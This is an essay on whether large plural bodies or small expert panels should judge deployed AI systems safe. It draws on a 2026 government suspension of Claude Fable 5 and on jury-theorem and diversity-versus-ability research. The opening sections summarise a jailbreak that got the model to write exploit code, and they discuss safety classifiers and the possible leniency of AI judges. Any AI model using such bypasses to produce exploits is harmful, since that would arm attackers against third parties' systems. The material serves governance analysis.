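# Large plural bodies or small expert panels: who should decide whether deployed AI systems are safe

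## The decision and the bodies that could take it

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the company that built it already use, and somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough to stay in use. A decision body is the group of people or AI models whose votes settle that judgement. It may be a large plural body, which has many members with varied backgrounds (an electorate, a legislature, a citizens' assembly), or an expert panel, which is small and whose members are chosen for their knowledge of the matter. Supporters of large bodies often argue that others should follow a large body's verdict because pooling many votes makes it more likely to be correct. This is called the informational argument for deference. Supporters of panels answer that most voters know too little about AI systems for their votes to be worth pooling. Which kind of body judges more accurately is a separate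 question from who has the right to decide.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, launched Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026, but the model was no longer available three days later. It shares its core with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of partners in cyber defence because it finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to keep attackers from using that skill.

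Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model to get around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico's reporting, says that Bessent, the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and others then met to decide how to respond. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the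 company 90 minutes to take both models down.

Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. The body that decided on the directive was small, but its members held their places because of their political office rather than any knowledge of AI.

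The evidence before them is still disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

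Officials saw the matter differently. One told Axios that other models posed no national security threat because none exceeded the threshold Mythos had set. On that view, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's, regardless of what Amazon obtained by exploiting it in tests. Distrust also predated the launch. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls after a dispute over which foreign firms could use Mythos. There was also a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which takes this from Semafor, adds that nobody outside government knows the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that officials never raised it with the company.

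The government reversed its decision in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, it lifted all the controls, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the government's technical staff thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had justified the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced only that his office had worked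 with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied him.

### What a safety verdict contains

Much of the quarrel over Fable 5 arises because the word "safe" covers several judgements. One is a factual judgement about how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A body can be right or wrong about these things, and later events or better tests may show which.

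No test will determine how much harm is tolerable. Acceptable risk is the level of expected harm that a decision body is willing to allow in return for a system's benefits. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic replied that no developer can currently meet that standard, and that applying it across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Two people could agree on everything in Amazon's report and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and whether experts have any special authority on that question is disputed.

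Somebody then has to choose whether to keep the system in use, restrict it, or withdraw it. In June the government chose to restrict use by nationality, but Anthropic had no means of applying that restriction, so the result was a worldwide withdrawal. The later approval of Mythos 5 for selected organisations did work as a restriction. A vote between "safe" and "unsafe" would not have settled which of these actions to take.

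### False clearance and false alarm

A decision body can err by judging an unsafe system safe (a false clearance) or a safe system unsafe (a false alarm). The two errors harm different people. A false alarm over Fable 5 hurts Anthropic and its customers, including defenders who use such models to find flaws before attackers do. A false clearance hurts the owners of the systems that attackers then break into, and those owners may never have used the model.

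The costs also differ in size, and this changes what a body should do with a given belief. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *L* the loss from a false clearance and *A* the loss from a false alarm. Keeping the system in use has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and withdrawing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Withdrawal is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *L*).

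If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a false clearance would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1%, and even a body that thinks the system is 98% likely to be safe should pull it. A mistaken suspension does less harm if it is short, which lowers the threshold further. So the officials could have acted reasonably in June without believing that Fable 5 was probably dangerous. But they needed evidence that raised *p*, and if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound, Amazon's report should have raised it very little.

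The model's own safeguards involve the same trade-off. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks harmful. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. The new filter that helped end the suspension flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. In effect, the settlement replaced a suspension of the whole model with many more blocks on individual requests.

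Claims that one kind of body is "more accurate" than another can mislead unless they count two errors separately, clearing an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one. Suppose that 5 of every 100 deployed systems are unsafe. A body that clears every system it sees will miss every unsafe one, yet its competence (the probability that a voter or body judges a case correctly) will be 95%.

### What changes once a system is in use

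Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's finding reached the White House two days after release. A verdict on a deployed system is always provisional because people the developer did not choose keep supplying new evidence.

Anthropic put the model's reach at hundreds of millions of people, and after the suspension it opened a public programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks. Wide use gives some support to the case for large bodies, because thousands of users may notice failures that no panel would think to test for. But it doesn't follow that those users should vote on what the failures mean.

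The need for speed, however, favours a small body. No legislature or citizens' assembly can meet within 90 minutes, and if attackers really are exploiting a flaw, waiting for one could be the most harmful choice. But only the first step, taking Fable 5 offline, was urgent. The final decision came 18 days later, which would have given a slower and larger body time to hear evidence if one had existed. The same few officials handled both steps, though the emergency did not require it. The order of judgement and release matters even more for models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then copy and run). As the South African outlet TechCentral points out, no authority can recall such a model, so a judgement made after release comes too late to withdraw it.

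### Candidate bodies

Large plural bodies have made roughly this kind of decision before. In a 1978 referendum, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The European Union's legislature passed the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, including social scoring. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members drawn by lot from the public, who spent five weekends over about five months on abortion law alone. A crowd of raters is a looser kind of plural body. On the social network X, users rate proposed corrections to posts through Community Notes, and a correction appears only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

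The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees are familiar expert panels. Outside specialists vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, sometimes years after it went on sale, and the agency then decides whether to follow the vote.

AI models could also do the judging. An AI judge is an AI model that rates or approves the output or conduct of an AI system, as Fable 5's classifiers already do one exchange at a time. A panel of AI judges would pool the votes of several models on whether a whole system is safe. It could cast a thousand votes in minutes, so it seems to combine the size of an electorate with the speed of an emergency committee. But because the judges are themselves AI models, they may all make the same mistakes, and they may be too lenient toward a system that resembles them.

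### Who decides at the end of 2026, and who might

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release a model and whether to keep it available, unless the government intervenes. Congress had passed no meaningful AI law by July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. CAISI tests models from five large developers, but under voluntary agreements, as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but kept the document and its metrics private, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The government also retains the export-control power it invoked in June, although a lawyer at the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground".

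The newest arrangement is the accord that President Trump signed in late September with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the terms the White House announced on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance. The accord therefore gives these roles to company directors, company staff and an auditor the company hires. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. It creates no outside body with the power to stop a release or withdraw a model.

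About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter on 13 October that voluntary commitments are not enough. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) summarises their demand for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of serious incidents, which the signatories want made public eventually. They also want developers to keep frontier models isolated from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The summary lists no members for the body and no power to recall a model already in use. The registry could still be useful to any later decision-making body, large or small, because in June the public had to piece together the evidence from leaks and Anthropic's own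 posts.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed something closer to a true expert panel. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a "majority-independent board" and mentions winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and seats for industry and government. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the body's tests to enter the US market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among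 the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

The proposal is much weaker on systems already in use. Developers would "work with" the body on critical flaws that emerge after release, but the text gives it no power to withdraw a model. The proposal would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute and, as TechCentral observes, would leave the government free to use export controls again. The plan may since have moved further from government. By late September, the three companies were reportedly planning a standards authority of their own (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

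Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give the decision to a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal, which he published in June. Qualified third parties would have to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The agency could then block a model or withdraw one already in use. This is the only one of these proposals that includes an explicit power over deployed systems. The officials holding that power would rely on specialist evaluators, the people or organisations that test a system and report to whoever decides. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI's rival framework,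 published the same month, also includes an evaluator, but one that cannot block deployment.

None of these schemes, as published or reported, gives ordinary citizens a vote. Hassabis writes that questions about values should not be left to technologists alone, but his board would set the pass mark for his safety tests and so decide how much risk is acceptable. Amodei's approach could give lay people a say after harm has occurred. The *Advanced AI Framework* that accompanied his essay (Anthropic, 2026) would preserve state-law claims against developers even when they had complied with the federal regime. Many such claims go to a jury in American courts, so jurors with no training in AI could find that a system the agency had cleared was not safe enough.

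## What theory says about numbers and competence

The informational argument for deference depends on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. He considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and worked out how the majority's chance of being right changes as the group grows.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem has two premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states in modern terms. Every voter has the same competence *p*, and *p* is greater than one half. The voters' errors are also independent, which real votes seldom are. For an odd number of voters *n*, the majority is then right with probability

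*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those *k* voters form a majority. Condorcet's result is that *P*(*n*) rises as *n* grows and gets as close to 1 as you like.

Law & Liberty's *The Dangers of an Engaged Judiciary*, an essay on American courts, considers three legislators who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single legislator. With five legislators the figure is 68.3%, and the formula gives about 98% for 101.

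To see why the number rises, suppose two more people join the three. They can change the result only if the three split 2–1 and both newcomers side with the minority. The three have a correct 2–1 majority 43.2% of the time, and both newcomers are wrong 16% of the time, so the newcomers overturn a correct verdict in 6.9% of cases. The three have a wrong 2–1 majority 28.8% of the time, and both newcomers are right 36% of the time, so the newcomers correct a wrong verdict in 10.4% of cases. The difference is the 3.5-point gain from three voters to five. In general, the gain from adding two voters is a positive number multiplied by 2*p* − 1.

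That last factor is negative when *p* is below one half, so adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When *p* is 0.4, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters, 31.7% with five, and about 2% with 101.

In the version of the theorem most common in the literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, each juror must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. If most AI systems are safe, voters can be right more than half the time overall and still fail this condition. Suppose that 5 in 100 deployed systems are unsafe, and that each voter recognises 95% of the safe ones but only 40% of the unsafe ones. Each voter is right 92% of the time overall, and a majority of 101 such voters would be right 95% of the time. The majority would almost never flag a safe system, but it would catch only about 2% of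 the unsafe ones, compared with 40% for a single voter.

### Why courts might defer to legislatures

Law & Liberty uses the theorem to explain why judges might hesitate to strike down laws. Judges may well be cleverer than legislators. Louis Lusky, who clerked for Justice Harlan Stone at the Supreme Court, thought few officeholders could compare with most of the justices. But if legislators do even slightly better than chance, a large chamber can decide better than a judge who would outperform any one of its members. A judge who cares about good policy then has a reason to let the chamber's decision stand. The essay offers this only as a sketch, since legislatures will not always meet the theorem's assumptions.

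The argument does not extend to a single executive, because a president has one vote and there are no others to pool it with. The essay adds that it need not cover bureaucracies either, which makes sense, since an agency may employ thousands of people without asking them to vote. On this reasoning, nobody owed the few officials behind the June directive against Fable 5 any deference on informational grounds.

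In *The Lure of Large Numbers* (2010), Ferejohn reviewed books by two legal scholars, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who both argue that courts should often defer to "many minds". Vermeule would have courts defer especially to the executive because it has far more people than a court. Ferejohn replies that an institution's competence depends only partly on its size. An organisation also has to get its members to gather information and pass it up to whoever decides, and Congress and the executive both make their important decisions near the top. Hierarchy may help an agency build expertise but also make it harder for that expertise to reach the people who decide.

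Sunstein is more cautious about when the argument works, and Ferejohn lists his conditions. Voters must judge the same proposition, the average voter must be more likely right than wrong, votes must be independent, and there must be no systematic bias. I expect most disputes about AI to be about competence and bias, but the first condition is already hard to meet. If one voter calls a system unsafe when it could help an amateur attacker and another only when it could help a government, they are answering different questions, and counting their votes together does not pool information about either. A decision body could fix this by first settling the acceptable risk and then asking whether the system exceeds it. The question would then also have a correct answer before the vote, as the theorem requires.

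Law & Liberty concedes that courts have one advantage over legislatures. Legislators mostly predict what a law will do, and they can pass it without holding a hearing. Judges see a law after it has taken effect, and litigants give them thousands of pages on what happened. A body that judges an AI system already in use is in the same position as the judges, because it has records of actual failures, which someone has to read.

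### How much better a panel must be

*The Federalist*, the essays written in support of the US Constitution, claimed that a small group of better-informed people would choose a president more wisely than the general public. *Epistemic aspects of representative government* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2011) asks how much better informed the members of the small group must be to make up for having fewer votes.

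If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, Condorcet's formula gives their majority a 99.9% chance of being right. Members of an 11-person expert panel would each need to be right about 88% of the time to match that. If they were each right 80% of the time, the panel would be right 98.8% of the time and reach about 16 times as many wrong verdicts as the large body. The formula therefore strongly favors the large body, whose members need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

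The result is extremely sensitive to how far the voters' competence exceeds one half, however. If the competence of the 1,001 voters falls from 0.55 to 0.51, their majority is right only 74% of the time, less often than a majority of 11 panellists with a competence of 0.6 each. If it falls to 0.49, the majority is right 26% of the time. A change of six percentage points in voter competence therefore takes the large body from near-certainty to much worse than guessing, while the same change in the panellists' competence would affect the panel's accuracy far less.

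It is hard to establish whether voters are right more or less than half the time. For a voter who is right 55% of the time, it takes about 400 scored verdicts to put that accuracy two standard errors above chance. Pooling many voters' records helps in estimating their average accuracy, but someone must still know the correct answers, and cases that everyone judges wrongly for the same reason add little information. For deployed AI systems, correct answers are scarce, and they expose false clearances more often than false alarms. An attack may show that a system was wrongly cleared, but a false alarm usually goes undetected because a system that has been withdrawn can't be observed operating safely.

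### When members differ in competence

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally competent. If they aren't, a larger body can be worse than a smaller one. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60% of the time, and the majority decides, the group is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker members can outvote the expert. Adding two more such members lowers accuracy slightly further. Accuracy then rises as more join, but even with 30 weaker members the body is still a little less reliable than the expert alone. Adding two members who are as competent as each other improves on the expert's accuracy only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

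Adding members to a real committee often lowers its average competence, but it also makes it easier to outvote an individual's mistake. Karotkin and Paroush studied in 2003 whether such a committee has a best finite size or should keep growing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the answer depends on assumptions about the members. As a rule of thumb, when everyone is only slightly better than chance, a body four times as large is about equally accurate if its members' edge over one half is half as great. A body of 101 with competence 0.60 and a body of 405 with competence 0.55 are both right about 98% of the time. If expansion lowers competence to 0.54 instead, the larger body is right only 95% of the time. So when the edge shrinks faster than the rule allows, there is a best size, and it may be quite small. In the extreme case, the newcomers' competence falls toward one half so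 quickly that the majority's accuracy does too.

Counting every vote equally is what does the damage here, and the mathematics offers a remedy. Start with even odds that a system is unsafe. A vote of "unsafe" from someone with competence *p* should multiply those odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote of "safe" should divide them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

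log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

An expert who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of their answer by 9, while a voter who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. Five such voters who agree multiply the odds by about 7.6, so one expert who disagrees still outweighs them, but six multiply the odds by about 11.4 and outweigh the expert. Someone who is right exactly half the time gets no weight, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer. With these weights, adding an independent voter can never make the body worse.

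Deciding by simple majority also treats safe and unsafe systems as equally likely and the two possible errors as equally harmful. If only 5 in 100 systems are unsafe, the odds that a given system is unsafe start at 1 to 19, and the weighted vote for withdrawal must be strong enough to overcome those odds. If a false clearance does more harm than a false alarm, less evidence is needed. The two corrections cancel when a false clearance is exactly 19 times as harmful, and a simple majority is then the right rule. If the ratio is lower than 19, the body should require more than half of the total weight to withdraw a system, and if it is higher, less than half.

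A body that cannot tell whether its members have a 0.49 or a 0.55 chance of being right cannot weight their votes properly. Credentials are the obvious substitute, but the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that any proxy for competence might mislead, so leaving out people without a degree, for example, could lower the group's competence. Excluding them may also be unjust even if the proxy is sound. A weight that suits a member on one question may not suit them on another. A machine-learning researcher may be an excellent judge of how a jailbreak works and a poor one of what it would do to a hospital's computers.

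### Choosing members and teaching them

A body can grow without its members becoming less competent. If a lottery picks the members, as it did for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 1,000 of them will on average be as competent as 100. The objection that larger bodies have weaker members applies mainly to those that admit the best people first and then work down the list. A lottery, however, gives up the chance to select members who are more competent than the population average.

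Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy can bring especially competent people to public office. They attribute this partly to selection (who gets in) and partly to treatment (how the institution affects officeholders). If they are right, a legislature resembles both a large body and an expert panel, since it has hundreds of members and some filtering for ability. But voters choose representatives for many reasons, and skill at judging AI systems is unlikely to be among the important ones. A legislature that is well selected for making tax law may therefore not be well selected for reading an account of a jailbreak.

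For a body like the Irish one, teaching the members looks more promising than adding more. If 99 people each had a 52% chance of judging an AI system correctly, their majority would be right about 65% of the time. With 999 such people, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. If several weekends of evidence and questioning instead raised each of the original 99 to 60%, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The eight-point gain in competence therefore improves the majority's accuracy more than a tenfold increase in size, provided the votes remain independent, which is doubtful once everyone has heard the same lectures.

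The Stanford Encyclopedia treats each member's vote as the product of the information and influences behind it. Deliberation gives each member access to what the others know, so a body with varied backgrounds has more to share than one whose members all read the same journals. As members come to rely on the same sources, their judgements grow more alike. On Ferejohn's reading, Rousseau feared that public discussion in a corrupted state would bring intimidation and factions, so he wanted citizens to vote without it.

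How much any of this helps probably depends on the task. *The more the merrier?* (2018) examined strategic and combinatorial problems and found that large groups might not be preferable when problems are complex and have low demonstrability, meaning that someone with the right answer has difficulty proving it to others. AI safety seems to be partly this kind of problem. It is very hard to show that a system has no serious exploit, even though a working exploit is easy to demonstrate, and a body that clears a system has to believe something close to the claim that none exists.

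### Does diversity beat ability?

Condorcet's voters differ only in how often they are right. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, consider people who differ in how they look for an answer. Hong and Page's theorem has become a standard argument for large and varied bodies, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore made it a central part of her case for democracy.

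The model contains a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one of them is best. A problem-solver starts at some solution, moves to another that is at least as good, and stops when stuck. When one member of a group gets stuck, another may carry on from the same point. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that from every other solution at least one solver can find an improvement, and that one solver is better on average than each of the others. Under these assumptions, for suitable team and pool sizes, a team drawn at random outperforms an equally large team made up of the best performers in a bigger random pool.

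*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example in which two different solvers outperform two copies of the better one. There are four solutions, *a* to *d*, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The first solver can move from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, while the second can only move from *b* to *c*. The first is better on average, but two copies of it starting at *a* get stuck at *b*. Together, the two different solvers reach *d* from any starting point.

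Hong and Page also ran simulations. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent looked for high values by checking three fixed distances ahead, up to 12 steps away. Over 50 trials, teams of ten random agents averaged 94.53 and teams of the ten best averaged 92.56. With 20 agents per team, the gap narrowed to less than one point. In a representative run, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. Because ability varied so little, the random teams needed only a small benefit from diversity to come out ahead.

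Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked both halves of the paper. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two solutions have equal value. She argued that even with this assumption, the theorem has almost no content. The random team is so large that it almost certainly includes every type of solver, and the assumptions guarantee that all types together always succeed. The team of the "best" is made up only of copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. In her illustration, 50 solvers drawn from six types beat 50 copies of the best type, but this result is no help to an employer with six applicants. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies come from simplifying the model to a finite set of solutions, and said that in a more general version the best solvers would be similar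 but not identical.

Thompson reproduced the simulation result but disputed its cause. If diversity were responsible, teams chosen to be as diverse as possible should do even better than random ones. In her runs, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the gain came from randomness, which also helps many algorithms.

Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, although he thought her point about randomisation valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended diversity as the explanation and concluded that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Romaniega then replaced the cloning assumption and others with ones he considers more realistic, and got a theorem of similar form in which ability beats diversity. Reijula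 and Kuorikoski, in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and reached what I think is the fairest verdict, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models cannot show whether or when it does.

The model assumes that everybody agrees on the value of a solution once they see it. This describes the search for flaws in AI systems reasonably well. If one tester finds a prompt that gets past a safeguard, others can run it and see, and a tester with unusual habits may find what a team of similar specialists all miss. But people who agree that a flaw exists can still disagree about whether it makes the system unsafe. In June, Anthropic and the government assessed the same jailbreak very differently. So the theorem, whatever its merits, supports recruiting varied people to test a system, but is much less useful for deciding who should vote on the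 results.

The other is the cloning, which is absurd for job applicants but ordinary for AI judges, since anyone with access to a model can run a thousand copies of it. If the copies all get stuck where the original does, adding more of them doesn't improve the result.

In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), simulated agents tried to choose the better of two options from imperfect cues, a simpler task that is closer to a safety verdict. The paper identified conditions in which diversity mattered more and others in which ability did. Its review of earlier work suggests that diversity tends to matter more when people estimate a quantity, and ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. A safety verdict involves both kinds of task, since estimating how often attackers will misuse a system resembles the first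 and working out whether an exploit gives them anything new resembles the second.

### Vermeule's objections, applied to AI

In *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory*, Vermeule (2009) set out general problems with arguments that groups decide better than individuals, and concluded that such arguments are "of low utility for legal theory". That conclusion is slightly at odds with the deference to Congress and the executive that Ferejohn found in Vermeule's book. The objections are still good, and they can be applied to a body that judges AI systems.

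Vermeule first asks whose minds are supposed to do the thinking. Advocates often leave this vague, which is easy to do with AI. Fable 5 had users in many countries, an American regulator, and potential victims who had never heard of it. "The public" could mean any of these groups, and each has seen different evidence. A crowd of raters is even less clearly defined, because its members choose themselves. A citizens' assembly is clearly defined, because its lottery must draw from a specified population. An expert panel is too, although specifying its members does not show that they are the right ones.

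His next objection is that enlarging a group can make each member less competent. People take less trouble, sometimes far less, when their vote is unlikely to matter. Suppose each of the other voters decides by tossing a fair coin. One vote then decides the outcome about 25% of the time on a panel of 11 and about 8% of the time in an assembly of 99. In an electorate of about ten million, the chance is roughly 1 in 4,000, and far lower if opinion leans even slightly one way. Few voters would study a long technical report for so small a chance of affecting the result. According to Ferejohn, Condorcet thought competence was scarce and did not believe that decision bodies could grow very large without losing it. This objection seems to me close to decisive against a referendum on a particular AI model. It has less force against an assembly of 99 people who have set aside several weekends and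 know that their votes count.

Many people may also contribute to a decision that finally passes through a bottleneck of one person or a small group, and whatever those few fail to understand is lost. If Anthropic's account of June is accurate, this happened to the favourable view that the government's own testers took of Fable 5's old safeguards. An advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration faces a milder version, because the agency may disregard its vote. A bottleneck can also form before the vote. An assembly that hears from only one evaluator, and believes everything it hears, will be right about as often as that evaluator is, whether it has 11 members or 1,001. Giving a large body the final say therefore removes only the bottleneck at the end.

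Vermeule adds that the real choice is usually between many minds and many other minds. A panel of 11 experts draws on the work of thousands of researchers and testers, and an assembly can too if somebody presents that work to it. So the calculation comparing 1,001 voters with 11 probably exaggerates the panel's disadvantage, because it leaves out what the voters have learned from others.

Finally, he points out that accuracy takes resources, so a sensible institution does not pursue it without limit. Convening 99 people for five weekends to reconsider every jailbreak would waste their time, and the developer would often have fixed the flaw before they voted. The same effort might be worthwhile for a model that hundreds of millions of people use and that officials have already taken offline.

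## What theory says about votes that are not independent

Under Condorcet's theorem, a large body is almost infallible only if its voters' errors are independent, so that knowing one voter is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but their errors can still be linked if they all read the same material beforehand.

### Common causes

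Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economists, at the end of 2007, whether a recession is coming. The economists are not allowed to talk to each other, and the government follows the majority. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will read them the same way and get the answer wrong. A mistaken theory of how markets move can also mislead them all, as can weather that gives them all headaches. Even though the economists haven't influenced each other, learning that some of them are wrong should make you expect more of the others to be wrong.

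Philosophers call such a shared influence a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes causal independence, where no opinion affects another, from probabilistic independence, where no opinion carries information about another. A secret ballot can make votes causally independent, but jury theorems need some form of probabilistic independence.

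Some correlation between votes is harmless, because competent voters who judge the same system will tend to agree on what is true of it. Correlation is a problem when it remains even after you know the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, offer a simple test. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty, and you learn that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". You would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake. If the votes were independent in the way Condorcet assumed, the first ten would not change what you expect of the eleventh.

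Votes on Fable 5 would not have been independent, since the public had little information beyond leaks and Anthropic's own posts. A million people who have read the same posts do not have a million separate pieces of evidence. A panel of experts would have the same problem, since specialists learn the same methods and often rely on the same test results.

### Two repairs to the theorem

The obvious way to restore independence is to hold the common causes fixed by considering only cases in which voters face the same evidence, with the same methods and under the same conditions. Nothing the voters share varies across these cases, so voters who do not influence each other will err independently. By the conditional jury theorem, Condorcet's result then holds again, provided that each voter's competence exceeds one half in every such circumstance.

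The premises that votes are independent given the circumstances and that voters are competent in every circumstance are rarely justified together. If you describe the circumstances in enough detail to capture all the common causes, some will be misleading, such as a trial in which honest-seeming witnesses lie, and most voters will get those cases wrong. If you describe them loosely, voters may plausibly be competent in each, but common causes remain and the errors are still correlated.

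Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence-sensitive theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, lets competence fall below one half in some circumstances. It requires only that competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, so that 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, and 0.7 at least as common as 0.3. Larger bodies are then still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling:

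P(the evidence points the right way) + ½ × P(the evidence is neutral).

"Evidence" here covers all the common causes. A very large body shows where the ceiling comes from. Its majority is almost certainly right if each voter is more likely right than wrong, almost certainly wrong if each is more likely wrong than right, and has an even chance of being right if each voter does. Dietrich and List had found a similar limit for juries that all hear the same evidence. However many jurors there are and however skilled they are, the jury's chance of being right cannot exceed the probability that the evidence would not mislead an ideal reader.

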